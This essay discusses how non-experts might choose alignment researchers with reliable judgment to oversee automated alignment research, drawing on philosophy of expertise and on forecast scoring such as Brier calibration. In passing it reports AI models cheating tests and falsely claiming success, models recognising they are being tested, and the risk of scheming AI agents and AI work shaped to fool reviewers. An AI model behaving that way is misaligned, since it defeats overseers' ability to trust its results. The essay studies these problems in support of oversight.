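# How to identify alignment researchers with reliable evaluative judgment

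## Why the choice of evaluators matters and what they must judge

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and on detecting when they do not. Much of it is experimental. Researchers change how they train a model and check whether it lies or cheats less often, or put a model in a situation that rewards deception and record its behaviour. Other work is theoretical and concerns systems more capable than any that exist, so nobody can yet run experiments on them. The field is young, and few of its larger claims are settled.

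Evaluative judgment is the ability to tell good research proposals, results and arguments from bad ones. Every science needs people with this ability, but alignment research may come to depend on very few of them, because some AI developers and researchers plan to have AI systems do most of the work while a small group of people decides what to believe and act on. That group is the oversight panel, and whoever chooses its members is the selector. The selector may know less about alignment than the candidates do.

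### The plan to automate alignment research

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute describe one version of the plan. Developers build AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and use them for the experimental part of alignment research, which includes writing code, running experiments and designing tests. They confirm that the agents are not engaged in scheming, which means strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The agents then help produce the evidence that the next, more capable generation is safe. That generation does the same for its successor, and people hand over more of the research at each step. Bowkis and colleagues compare the human role in the later stages to that of a funding body, which reads what its grants have produced and decides where resources go next.

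The main argument for the plan is that safety work may otherwise come too late. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, argued in 2025 that this will probably happen if AI systems speed up the work of making AI more capable while safety work still depends on a small number of human researchers. He proposed aiming for AI systems that match top human experts at alignment research and whose work humans can still check.

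METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an outside view of how much research AI systems already do at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI but called that share uncertain. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of model training entirely on its own. Campbell (2026) reported Anthropic's own figure in September, in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

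Those numbers cover AI research in general. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) compares AI systems with 28 human researchers on ten known alignment failures. Each of the 28 had at least a year of technical safety experience and had written a paper on the failure in question. All ten failures had public benchmarks or automated auditing tools that could score a solution. According to the paper, the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, where a panel would have the most work to do.

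### Producing research and evaluating it

Evaluating research requires noticing what is wrong with someone else's work or missing from it, while producing research takes ideas, engineering skill and persistence. These abilities overlap, since a person who has run many experiments knows how they go wrong, but a list of publications is mostly evidence that someone can produce research. Automation also changes which ability is scarce. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more of the company's code, human review of that code became the bottleneck. Code is fairly easy to review because a reviewer can run it, so review may be an even tighter bottleneck for alignment research.

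A panel member's approvals are also harder to check than their objections. Other people can usually check a complaint that a paper overlooks some explanation, but a judgment that it overlooks nothing can't be checked in the same way. This matters because mistaken approvals let flawed results through.

Experience reviewing human colleagues' work may not fully carry over to AI work. Carlsmith points out that reviewers of human research often have good reason to think the author was trying to get the answer right, but may not have good reason to think this of an AI system. Bowkis and colleagues add that developers train AI systems partly on human approval. Where human judgment is flawed, this training favours work that looks right to reviewers, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones reviewers miss. They also expect AI systems to make mistakes that people would not think to look for, such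 as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model under study that it is being tested.

### Which research is hardest to evaluate

Carlsmith sorts research by the means available for checking it. Empirical work makes predictions that experiments can test. Formal work uses mathematics or logic, so other people can go through the steps. Conceptual work is research that neither experiments nor formal methods help much to check, so evaluators can only think and argue about it. His standard examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate. Within alignment, he includes research agendas, accounts of how AI systems might become dangerous, proposals that nobody can test yet, and overall arguments that a system is safe.

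Whether work counts as conceptual research depends on how it can be checked, not on how much abstract thought went into it. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith does not class it as conceptual research, because physicists could check it through its mathematics and predictions. Work can also change category. Ideas about models that deceive their trainers began as theory, and researchers now run experiments on some of them now that models are capable enough.

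Carlsmith expects evaluation to be hardest for conceptual work, based on how human experts have fared in other fields. Experts in physics and biology have often converged, while progress has been harder where experiments are difficult to run, as in parts of neuroscience and economics. In philosophy and politics, disagreement is widespread and lasting. He thinks careful thought still gives some signal in these fields, but a weaker one. Alignment researchers also disagree about which existing alignment work is good, and studies have measured how much.

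He is still fairly optimistic about the plan because he thinks empirical work can come first. AI systems could run many experiments on evaluation methods, and people could use the methods that hold up to judge conceptual work. Bowkis and colleagues are more doubtful. They distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy tasks, on which reasonable experts may disagree, and argue that experimental alignment research is full of fuzzy tasks. Researchers can measure a model's capability fairly directly, but to learn whether it would behave well when it has the power to do serious harm, they must use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how informative those are.

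So the dispute is over how much judgment is involved in work that looks purely experimental. It narrows at the final stage, since Carlsmith accepts that the safety argument for even the first automated researchers is partly conceptual.

### What a panel member judges

Evaluators must decide which proposals deserve researchers, computing power and money before any results exist. They have to judge whether each line of work is worth pursuing and whether the whole collection is broad enough. It can take years to learn whether they were right. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and others proposed debate as a way of supervising AI, in which AI systems argue against each other and a human judges the exchange. Eight years later, Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, still called it unclear whether debate and similar methods work for the hardest research tasks. A panel can eventually learn that it backed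 a bad idea, but it seldom learns that it turned down a good one, because a rejected proposal may never be tested unless someone else takes it up.

Once a result arrives, a panel member has to judge whether it supports its authors' claim. Researchers can check part of this, sometimes within days or weeks, by rerunning the experiment on the same model with one condition changed and seeing whether the effect survives. For example, they could catch the telltale file name by renaming the file. It is harder to tell whether behaviour in the experiment is evidence of behaviour in use. Later models and experiments may help answer this over months or years, but for very capable systems the direct test is too dangerous to run.

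A safety argument combines many results into a conclusion about a whole system. Groups similar to panels already judge such arguments. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One weakness was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used its models. METR objected to the sample size and to the framing and granularity of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys.

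METR reached that verdict without having to know whether the conclusion was true. Because a true conclusion can rest on a bad argument, judgments of safety arguments are especially hard to score. If a company deploys a system and nothing goes wrong, the argument may have been sound, or the company may have been lucky. If something does go wrong, the selector may learn the answer from the disaster that the argument was meant to rule out. The selector may therefore never be able to fully confirm a verdict that an argument holds.

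### Why undetected errors are dangerous

Most sciences survive long periods of error. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it despite a lack of evidence, and gave it up only after the Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. In alignment, however, an overly optimistic safety assessment can lead a company to deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the mistake, and there may be no chance to try again.

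Such an assessment can fail even when no single study contains a blunder. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next AI system is not scheming, and that all assume the same theory of how AI systems behave. Suppose, for illustration, that each paper has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If each paper is wrong exactly when the shared theory is wrong, the chance is still 20%. A panel member who checks each paper carefully but misses the common assumption will be far too confident.

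According to the same account, AI systems make this worse. Copies of one model may make the same mistakes because they share their training. AI systems can also write more papers than people have time to read, and may eventually make arguments that people can't follow. Recent models' errors have mostly been easier to catch than these. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7, an April 2026 model, tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to become harder to spot as developers give AI systems work that is harder to verify.

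They list careful selection and training of judges as one way to improve human judgment on these tasks, but expect it to fall short because human judgment is itself limited. They look instead to AI systems whose skill on checkable tasks carries over to uncheckable ones, and to methods that break a hard question into easier parts. The second approach still leaves some parts to human judges, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about the next real one. Selecting good judges still matters for those parts, though even the best available may not be good enough.

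### Reliability and validity

A judge is reliable if they give the same verdict each time they see the same material, and valid if the verdict is right. Suppose a judge reads 20 reports, each claiming that some training method makes a model more honest, and reads them again six months later with no memory of the first reading. In ten of the reports, the model could tell it was being tested, so the claim is unsupported. The judge pays attention to sample sizes and clear statistics, never considers whether the model could tell it was being tested, and approves the same 14 reports both times. The judge is perfectly reliable, but eight of those 14 reports are flawed, so the judge has accepted eight bad reports and rejected four good ones. Only 8 of the 20 verdicts are correct, while tossing a coin would get about 10 right.

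Unreliability, however, does limit validity. If a judge changes their mind on 30% of yes-or-no questions between two readings without learning anything new, one of the two verdicts on each of those questions must be wrong. The judge is therefore wrong at least 15% of the time, averaged over both readings.

The distinction between reliability and validity also applies to groups. Physicists once agreed that the aether existed, and they were wrong. The distinction causes trouble for anyone selecting judges because reliability is much easier to measure than validity. Anyone can give a judge the same reports twice, or give them to two judges, and compare the verdicts without knowing the right answers. Measuring validity requires ground truth, meaning an answer established independently of the judge, and for much of what a panel decides, no such answer exists.

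### Five panel members from forty candidates

Choosing outside judges of AI work is already a practical matter. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, on the company's commitment to host embedded third-party evaluators. In the October assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check. Outside readers therefore have to rely on the judgment of the people who saw that evidence.

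A company's board, a government institute or a foundation might have to pick 5 panel members from 40 alignment researchers. The candidates have papers, public opinions and colleagues with views about them, and some have made predictions that have since come true or failed. None has a long record of judgments that have been checked against what turned out to be true. The selector has to decide before most of the questions facing the panel have answers.

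This selector would do badly by choosing at random. Suppose, as a simplification, that 10 of the 40 have good judgment and the other 30 do not. A random panel of five would contain 1.25 good judges on average. About 22% of such panels would contain none, and only about 9% would have a majority of good judges. A selector who could identify the ten good judges could do far better, but identifying them may take much of the same expertise as the panel's own work.

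## How a non-expert can tell which experts to trust

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a person can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Testing what a doctor says about illness seems to take medical knowledge, so apparently only another doctor could do it. The patients who most need a doctor would then be the least able to find one. A selector choosing an oversight panel may be in the same position.

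In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) gave this question a more precise form, which he called the novice/2-expert problem. A novice hears two apparent experts contradict each other and has to decide which to believe. The novice has no opinions on the subject, or too little confidence in them to use them, and can't become an expert before the decision is due. Goldman was answering the philosopher John Hardwig, who had argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman replied that a novice who lacks those reasons can still have grounds for thinking that one expert's reasons are better than another's. Suppose a man sits in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby describes the make and colour of each passing car. If he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold, he should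 stop believing the descriptions, and he can decide this without checking any of the cars.

Goldman defined an expert as someone who holds a large body of true beliefs about a field, far more than most people do, and can use them to answer new questions. In a weaker sense, an expert knows the existing evidence and what leading researchers think of it, but may be wrong about the field's main questions. A panel candidate who is an expert only in the weaker sense could summarise every paper on deceptive AI systems while misjudging which of them are right. Michel Croce, in *On What It Takes to Be an Expert*, defines experts by their capacity to advance their discipline, and rejects definitions based on helping laypeople. Whether or not that is the right definition, a selector needs people who can give sound verdicts to others who will act on them, and a researcher can advance a field without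 being good at that.

Goldman listed five kinds of evidence a novice might have: the arguments each expert gives, agreement from other experts, appraisal by people who rate or certify experts, signs of the experts' interests or biases, and the experts' track records. He did not claim the list was complete or test it on any particular field. For someone selecting alignment researchers, some of the five are much more useful than others.

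### Judging a debate without knowing the subject

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a novice cannot find out whether it is true, and exoteric if a novice can. Most premises in a technical argument are esoteric. A novice also can't tell how strongly the premises support the conclusion, especially when another expert says they don't. So a novice can seldom reach a justified belief by following the argument.

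The novice can still watch how the experts answer each other. Suppose Ana answers every objection Ben raises, while Ben cannot answer most of hers. The best explanation may be that Ana knows more, in which case her conclusion is more likely to be right. Goldman also counts quick, fluent replies as weak evidence of mastery, but warns that a well-coached witness can produce them too.

His critics think even this is too generous. Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that a well-prepared debater will outshine an expert with no special skill in debate, and that disputes like the one over climate change persist partly because both sides sound convincing to outsiders. Thomas Grundmann, in *Experts*, adds that a novice could improve the test by counting only good objections and correct answers, but would need expertise to recognize them.

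Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, offers a narrower test that avoids this difficulty. She asks whether a person keeps repeating a publicly refuted claim without responding to the refutation. In her example, a denier of evolution says that no transitional fossils exist. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the denier repeats the claim. A layperson can see that this isn't a reply. If the denier had said that some of the fossils were reptiles, the layperson could no longer tell whether the denier had answered the refutation, since that has the form of a reply.

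Anderson's test works for alignment researchers, though it will exclude few of them. Suppose a researcher claims that a training method makes a model honest, and a critic objects that the model could tell it was being tested. A selector can notice if the researcher's next three papers repeat the claim without mentioning the objection. But if the researcher replies that the model's internal activity showed no sign of recognising the test, the selector can't judge whether that is a good answer. Most serious candidates reply to their critics, so Anderson's test removes some bad judges but doesn't rank the rest. A selector should give very little weight to how well a researcher debates in general, particularly on questions about future AI systems, where no experiment can show that a fluent speaker is wrong.

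### When agreement counts as evidence

The fact that more experts hold a view doesn't always give a novice more reason to accept it. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so a thousand followers give a novice no more reason to accept the guru's opinion than the guru alone does.

He shows why with probability theory. Suppose two experts, X and Y, both believe a disputed claim H. The weight of X's opinion is the probability that X would believe H if it were true, divided by the probability that X would believe H if it were false.

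P(X believes H, given that H is true) / P(X believes H, given that H is false)

Learning that Y agrees multiplies this by another ratio:

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

If Y is just as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right, the second ratio equals 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing, even if Y follows X only 40% of the time. It counts as evidence only if Y would sometimes have caught X's mistake.

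Suppose that an expert, X, believes 80% of true claims of some kind and 40% of false ones, so X is twice as likely to believe a true claim as a false one. A novice who is 50% confident in such a claim should move to 67% on hearing that X believes it. If a second expert, Y, is equally accurate and reaches the same view independently, the novice should move to 80%. If Y instead adopts X's opinions nine times in ten whether or not they are true, hearing that Y agrees should leave the novice at 67%.

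Goldman describes two ways a second expert's agreement can add support for a first expert's belief. The second expert may have reached the belief separately, for example through a different experiment, or may have heard the first expert's reasons, looked for objections the first had missed, and found answers to them. Without evidence of either, a larger group may deserve less trust than a smaller one. Goldman would not advise a novice to believe creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, because he thinks creationists depend more on their opinion leaders. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to him that novices could assume independence unless they had evidence against it. Goldman disagreed because people who work in the same field are very often influenced by the same third person.

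David Coady challenged Goldman's argument in 2006. Grundmann treats such objections as technical, but at least one ground for doubt has practical consequences. A follower may have chosen whom to follow with some care. Suppose a novice thinks X is equally likely to be a good judge, with the ratio of 2 above, or a worthless one whose opinions are coin tosses. The novice hears that X believes H and moves from 50% to 59%. The novice then learns that Y repeats whatever X says, and that Y would follow a good judge 90% of the time but a worthless one only 30% of the time. The novice should now move up to 63%, because Y's choice to follow X is evidence that X is a good judge. Goldman's formula allows for this, but his description of followers as slavish makes it easy to miss. A crowd of followers therefore provides some evidence if its members can recognise a good leader, though a thousand followers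 who all relied on the same reputation provide little more than one does.

Levy objects that a novice cannot measure how independent experts are of one another. Scientists rely on each other constantly. A biologist accepts much of evolutionary theory on trust, and drops whole lines of research because colleagues have abandoned them. Some of this deference is healthy and some is herding, and Levy argues that telling them apart takes detailed knowledge of the field.

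Counting how many experts agree is hard to rely on in alignment, because the field is small, many of its researchers read the same papers and have worked together, and they have no consensus on the larger questions. Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgment until a consensus forms, but a selector with a panel to fill can't wait. Agreement is still useful when a selector can see that people reached the same view in different ways. If a researcher who thinks the danger from AI is slight and another who thinks it is extreme both say that an experiment is flawed, they are less likely to have copied each other than two members of the same team. A selector can also get independent opinions by asking people separately, before they have talked to each other.

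### Credentials and experts who vouch for experts

Goldman treats degrees, accreditation and work experience as appraisals by other experts, who have certified that a person has mastered the field's methods and basic facts. Anderson uses such evidence to rank people on eight levels, from laypeople, through people with science degrees and scientists from other fields, to active researchers, researchers whose findings others build on, and the leaders of the field. She thinks the weight of a person's testimony rises especially steeply over the last three levels, and that anyone with a web browser can find out a person's level.

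Credentials don't certify that a person's current opinions are true. According to Grundmann, awards and citation counts mainly reflect past expertise, and controversial papers and survey articles collect unusually many citations. Peer reviewers accept papers they find important and well argued, whether or not they agree with them. Levy points out that in lasting disputes both sides have excellent credentials. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, was an ally of campaigners who set out to cast doubt on mainstream science.

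Scientists also judge one another by a method that the philosopher Philip Kitcher called calibration in 1993, which is unrelated to the calibration of probability estimates. In direct calibration, a scientist compares a colleague's opinions with her own. In indirect calibration, she relies on the opinions of scientists she has already calibrated directly. Both methods start from her own opinions about the subject, so Goldman's novice can't use either. A selector who knows some alignment research can, but the results will be only as good as the selector's judgment.

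Choosing experts by how often they agree with the selector works poorly when the selector's own judgment is weak. Suppose a selector compares yes-or-no verdicts with two candidates, one right 90% of the time and the other 60%, and everyone's mistakes are independent. A selector who is right 90% of the time will agree with the better candidate on 82% of questions and with the worse one on 58%. A selector who is right 60% of the time will agree with them on 58% and 52%, which is almost no difference. If a third candidate is also right only 60% of the time but makes exactly the same mistakes as this weaker selector, the two will agree on every question, and the third candidate will look like the best of the three.

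Credentials are also weaker evidence in alignment than in medicine or engineering. No body licenses alignment researchers, and a doctorate in machine learning, like a list of papers, mostly shows that someone can produce research. Grundmann proposes that laypeople accept as minimal experts the people whom science has selected by its normal procedures, which include training, open competition, openness to different positions and independence from outside motives, and then follow the consensus among them. He adds that this trust lapses when laypeople learn that a field has broken those standards. In alignment, the first step can help a selector narrow thousands of people to forty candidates, but following the consensus cannot narrow forty to five, because the candidates disagree. Alignment may also fail some of his conditions, since companies with a commercial interest in the answers employ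 many of the researchers and control access to the most capable models. Studies of peer nomination can help show whether reputation among colleagues is a better guide than formal credentials.

### Interests and biases

Evidence about an expert's interests is often the easiest kind to obtain. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues of published research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap may come from companies choosing to study drugs they already expected to do well, but a novice could still have learned something about a study's likely conclusion from its sponsor alone.

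Goldman thinks a bias shared by a whole field is more serious than one expert's bias, because a novice who consults other experts will encounter the same bias. For example, researchers may exaggerate the strength of their evidence to protect the field's funding. Levy doubts that novices can use evidence of bias even to compare two individuals. Climate sceptics accuse climate scientists of chasing grants and prestige, and scientists do need grants and want prestige. A novice would have to know how the field works to tell whose interests have distorted their judgment more.

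Both points apply to alignment. Some candidates own shares in an AI company or work for one. Others work for organisations whose funding depends on people believing that AI is very dangerous, and some have spent ten years publicly defending one view of the danger. A selector can list these interests in an afternoon but has no good way to weigh them against each other. Rejecting everyone with a stake would also exclude many of the people who have seen the most evidence, as the heavy redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic suggest.

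Grundmann distinguishes whether someone is an expert from whether a particular judgment comes from that expertise or from a stake in the outcome. An employee may be an excellent judge of other companies' work and a poor judge of her own employer's safety case. A selector can therefore use evidence of conflicts of interest to decide which questions a person should stay out of, and to avoid a panel whose members all have the same stake. Such evidence does little to identify good judges because, as Grundmann notes, people without expertise can also be honest and impartial.

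### Track records and the eclipse

A novice can sometimes check an expert's track record without being able to answer the questions in the expert's field. Goldman points out that a statement can be esoteric at one time, meaning only experts can judge it, and exoteric at another, meaning anyone can. His example is a prediction that people in Santa Fe, New Mexico, will see a solar eclipse on April 22, 2130. Ordinary people in the year 2000 could only guess whether it was true, but on the day itself, anyone in Santa Fe will be able to look up and see. If someone repeatedly makes such predictions long in advance and is repeatedly right, a novice can infer that this person has some special knowledge, without learning how to predict an eclipse.

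The same reasoning applies to repairs. A novice who doesn't know what will fix an air conditioner can still see that it works again after the repairer does what she proposed. Success is unlikely to be luck when there are very many possible answers, as when engineers first had to find a series of steps that would land a spacecraft on the moon.

Judging experts by their results has limits even where the results are visible. Levy observes that a driver can tell that new brake pads work but not that the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, suppose an alignment researcher says that a model tends to deceive its users and that a new training method has fixed this. A non-expert can see the score on a deception test improve, but the improvement doesn't show that the test measured a real tendency to deceive, or that the model has lost the tendency rather than learned to recognise the test. Grundmann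 adds that experts in some fields make few predictions, and that scientists check many predictions in laboratories, with results that laypeople can't interpret.

Even so, track record carries over to alignment better than the other four. Researchers predict how a model will behave after a change in training, or whether a published effect will reappear when someone else repeats the experiment, and a non-expert can check some of these predictions within weeks. Goldman had in mind novices such as jurors, who can't leave the courtroom to investigate the witnesses. A selector may have months and a budget, and can ask all forty candidates to predict the same results. This weakens Levy's argument that if a track record were easy to read, people would already have used it to settle the dispute. That is plausible for climate change, which has had decades of public attention, but nobody has collected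 comparable records for most alignment researchers.

Short track records mostly reflect luck, and separating luck from skill takes statistical scoring. But Alice Huang, in *Track Records*, found a problem that remains even when everyone can see complete and correctly scored records. In her simulation, a community of scientists estimates how often a coin lands heads. Each scientist tosses the coin once per round and updates their estimate, and some handle their evidence more accurately than others. After every toss, everyone sees how good each scientist's prediction was. In the baseline version, scientists use the records only to decide who is reliable. In the testimony version, they also move their own estimates towards those of the scientists with the best records.

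Surprisingly, the testimony version did worse over 100 rounds in two ways. The average scientist held less accurate opinions, and the scientists whom others relied on most were less likely to be the accurate ones. Early on, some scientists have good records by luck. Others copy them, and opinions cluster around a few people's mistakes. After that, it is hard to tell scientists apart by their records, because people with nearly the same opinion make nearly the same predictions.

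Huang tried two remedies. In the first, scientists ignored one another until the 51st round, and accuracy rose well above the original testimony version. In the second, half of them chose their informants at random instead of by track record, and accuracy improved less. She acknowledges that the model leaves out most of what scientists do, and that a similar model by Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman gave more hopeful results. In their model, scientists learned slowly whom to consult and saw the successes only of those they had consulted. So the harm depends on how fast and how widely news of success spreads.

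Huang's model predicts trouble when news spreads quickly and few results can be checked, as in alignment. A researcher who made one striking forecast in 2020 may have shaped what many colleagues now believe, and their agreement would then look like confirmation. A selector can guard against this by scoring only predictions that candidates made before they knew what others thought, and by waiting for more than a handful of results before treating anyone as proven.

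### Whether alignment is a cognitive island

In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, C. Thi Nguyen considers fields where outsiders can never check experts' claims for themselves. He calls a field obvious if it produces successes that an average adult can recognise, and subtle if outsiders have no such test. Axe-throwing is obvious, and so is aeronautical engineering, because planes rarely crash. Number theory is likely subtle, since most people can't tell a good proof from nonsense.

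Outsiders can still have reason to trust a subtle field if an obvious one depends on it. Nuclear engineers use the results of particle physics, and anyone can see that reactors work, so a layperson has reason to trust particle physicists and their rankings of one another. Nguyen also calls this indirect calibration, extending Kitcher's term from individual scientists to whole fields. A field that is both subtle and unconnected to any obvious field is a cognitive island. His candidates include morality, aesthetics and perhaps philosophy.

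A non-expert can often check whether an independent team has replicated a result in experimental alignment research. The field is also connected to machine learning, whose products visibly work, but this connection gives less reason to trust its experts than the one between reactors and particle physics. A chatbot that follows instructions shows that its developers can train models to behave well in ordinary use, but not whether they can predict the behaviour of much more capable models.

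Formal alignment work is closely tied to mathematics, so a selector can pay mathematicians with no stake in alignment to check a proof. The mathematicians can't certify that the theorem's assumptions fit real AI systems, which is often the point in dispute.

Conceptual questions in alignment, which neither experiments nor mathematics can settle, come closest to what Nguyen calls a cognitive island, a field where only experts can recognize other experts. Even these questions are not completely isolated, because some conceptual claims later become testable, as some early ideas about deceptive models did. Researchers who made definite claims before they could be tested now have a small record that a selector can check. Nguyen calls fields that are merely very hard for outsiders to check cognitive swamps. His example is high-end finance, which outsiders could not assess well enough to see the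 mortgage crash coming. Alignment as a whole is more like a swamp than an island, but the parts that a panel would most need to judge, such as the overall argument that a new system is safe, are also the most isolated.

Nguyen argues that people with some ability of their own can recognise others who are better and learn from them, even on a cognitive island, a subject where it takes expertise to recognise an expert. Some philosophers think expert advice is useless there, because only novices need it and novices can't find it. Nguyen warns, though, that people with poor judgment will choose advisers who share their errors and become more confident as a result. He calls this a runaway echo chamber, and stresses that it can trap honest and careful people. In alignment, a selector who wrongly believes that well-behaved models are safe would tend to see researchers who agree as especially perceptive.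 Once on the panel, those researchers would assure the selector that the belief was right.

Levy's view of ordinary novices leads to much the same conclusion. He thinks people use criteria like Goldman's to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust the people they endorse, and someone who distrusts universities will follow other endorsements just as carefully. This seems right for the isolated questions in alignment, but less convincing for questions that experiments can settle, where a selector can compare a prediction with a result without trusting any institution's view of the person who made it. Levy himself allows that deciding between experts may take less expertise than answering the question from scratch, since the person deciding can build on what both sides accept.

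### Who chooses the choosers

If choosing a panel takes expertise, then choosing the person who selects the panel takes expertise too. Levy raises this problem about Goldman's third kind of evidence, since a novice who relies on people who rate experts must first decide which raters to trust.

Goldman answers that the regress stops at people whose records a novice can check. If a few people have repeatedly been right about things that later became obvious, the novice can trust them to recognise other experts, and can extend some trust to the people they have trained. This works only if experts on a subject are also good at spotting other experts. Coady argues that they usually are, because experts on a subject tend to work closely together. Huang quotes him on this point, but her simulation gives a reason for caution, since the people her scientists recognised were often not the most accurate.

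Recommendations also become less reliable as they pass along a chain. Suppose ten of the forty candidates have good judgment, and a good judge names another good judge 80% of the time, while a poor judge does so only 25% of the time, the same as chance. If the selector starts with one verified good judge, the person that judge names has an 80% chance of being good. The chance falls to 69% for the next person and 63% for the one after that, and it settles at about 56% in a long chain. That is still more than twice as good as choosing at random, but most of the loss comes in the first few steps, so a selector should verify several people directly and ask each of them for names, instead of following one recommendation to the next.

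Universities face a version of this problem. Nguyen, drawing on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, describes a dean who can't judge job candidates outside the dean's own discipline and relies on the department. The department's members often can't judge the candidate's work either, so they count peer-reviewed publications, which leaves the decision to reviewers in the candidate's specialty. This works as long as the specialty is sound, and a dean has little way of finding out if it isn't.

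For conceptual questions in alignment, a selector may find nobody whose record could end the regress. The selector then has to start from trust they already have, as Levy says. One way to keep a single person's errors from deciding everything is to have several selectors who disagree about alignment choose separately. If one who thinks current methods are nearly sufficient and another who thinks them hopeless both name the same researcher as a fair judge of their opponents' arguments, they can't both have chosen that person merely for agreeing with them on that question.

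## Measuring calibration and separating skill from luck

To compare candidates by their track records, a selector has to turn each record into a number. Suppose a candidate says there is an 80% chance that an independent team will reproduce a published experiment, and the team succeeds. The candidate deserves some credit, though less than someone who said 95%. One forecast is very weak evidence about either of them, so the selector needs to know how to score many forecasts together and how many are enough.

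### Scoring a probability

Glenn Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) introduced the most common score for probability forecasts. The Brier score of one forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A candidate who says 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A person's overall score is the average across questions, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

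A scoring rule is proper if people can expect their best score by stating the probability they really believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if every other answer has a worse expected score. The Brier score meets this stricter standard. If a person believes that an event has probability p and states q, they expect to score

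p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the person's answer. The second term is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so an honest answer gives the lowest expected score. Someone who believes 70% has an expected score of 0.21 if they report 70% and 0.25 if they report 90%.

Some reasonable-looking scoring rules reward exaggeration. If the selector used the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of the squared difference, someone who believes 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%.

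The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It is the logarithm of the probability that a person gave to what happened, and it differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats probabilities near 0% and 100%. Suppose the true chance that an AI system will cause serious harm is 5%, and a panel member says 0.1%. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for this error is about the same as for saying 45% when the true chance is 50%. Under the logarithmic score, it is about 29 times the penalty for saying 45%. This seems better for judging safety, but one forecast of 0% for something that happens makes a person's whole score infinitely bad. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends reporting both scores along with calibration, which is sensible for human judges too. Roger Cooke devised a different score for judges who give ranges instead of single probabilities.

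### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

In 1973 Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into three parts.

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate them, the selector groups a person's forecasts by stated probability and finds the fraction of events in each group that happened. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probability and that fraction. Resolution, which measures discrimination, is the average squared gap between each group's fraction and the fraction for all the questions together, f. Both averages weight each group by its number of forecasts. Uncertainty is f(1 − f), which depends on the questions and not on the person. Statisticians usually call miscalibration "reliability", but it doesn't measure whether a judge gives the same verdict twice.

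Suppose Carla and Dan each predict whether ten published effects will reappear when another team reruns the experiments, and five do. Carla knows that about half of such effects reappear, so she says 50% every time. Dan says 95% for five of the effects, and four of those reappear. He says 5% for the other five, and one reappears.

| | Carla | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0.0225 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.09 |
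| Uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.1825 |

Carla is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts are useless because they give no reason to trust one experiment more than another. Dan is overconfident, but he can mostly tell which effects are real. If a selector learned to read his 95% as 80% and his 5% as 20%, the adjusted forecasts would score 0.16. No such adjustment would improve Carla's forecasts. When choosing panel members, a selector should therefore accept some miscalibration in people who discriminate well.

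Overconfidence can still cancel out a small amount of discrimination. If three of Dan's 95% effects and two of his 5% effects had reappeared, his resolution would have been 0.01 and his miscalibration 0.1225, for a score of 0.3625, much worse than Carla's. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) states that a forecast is useful only if its resolution is larger than its miscalibration.

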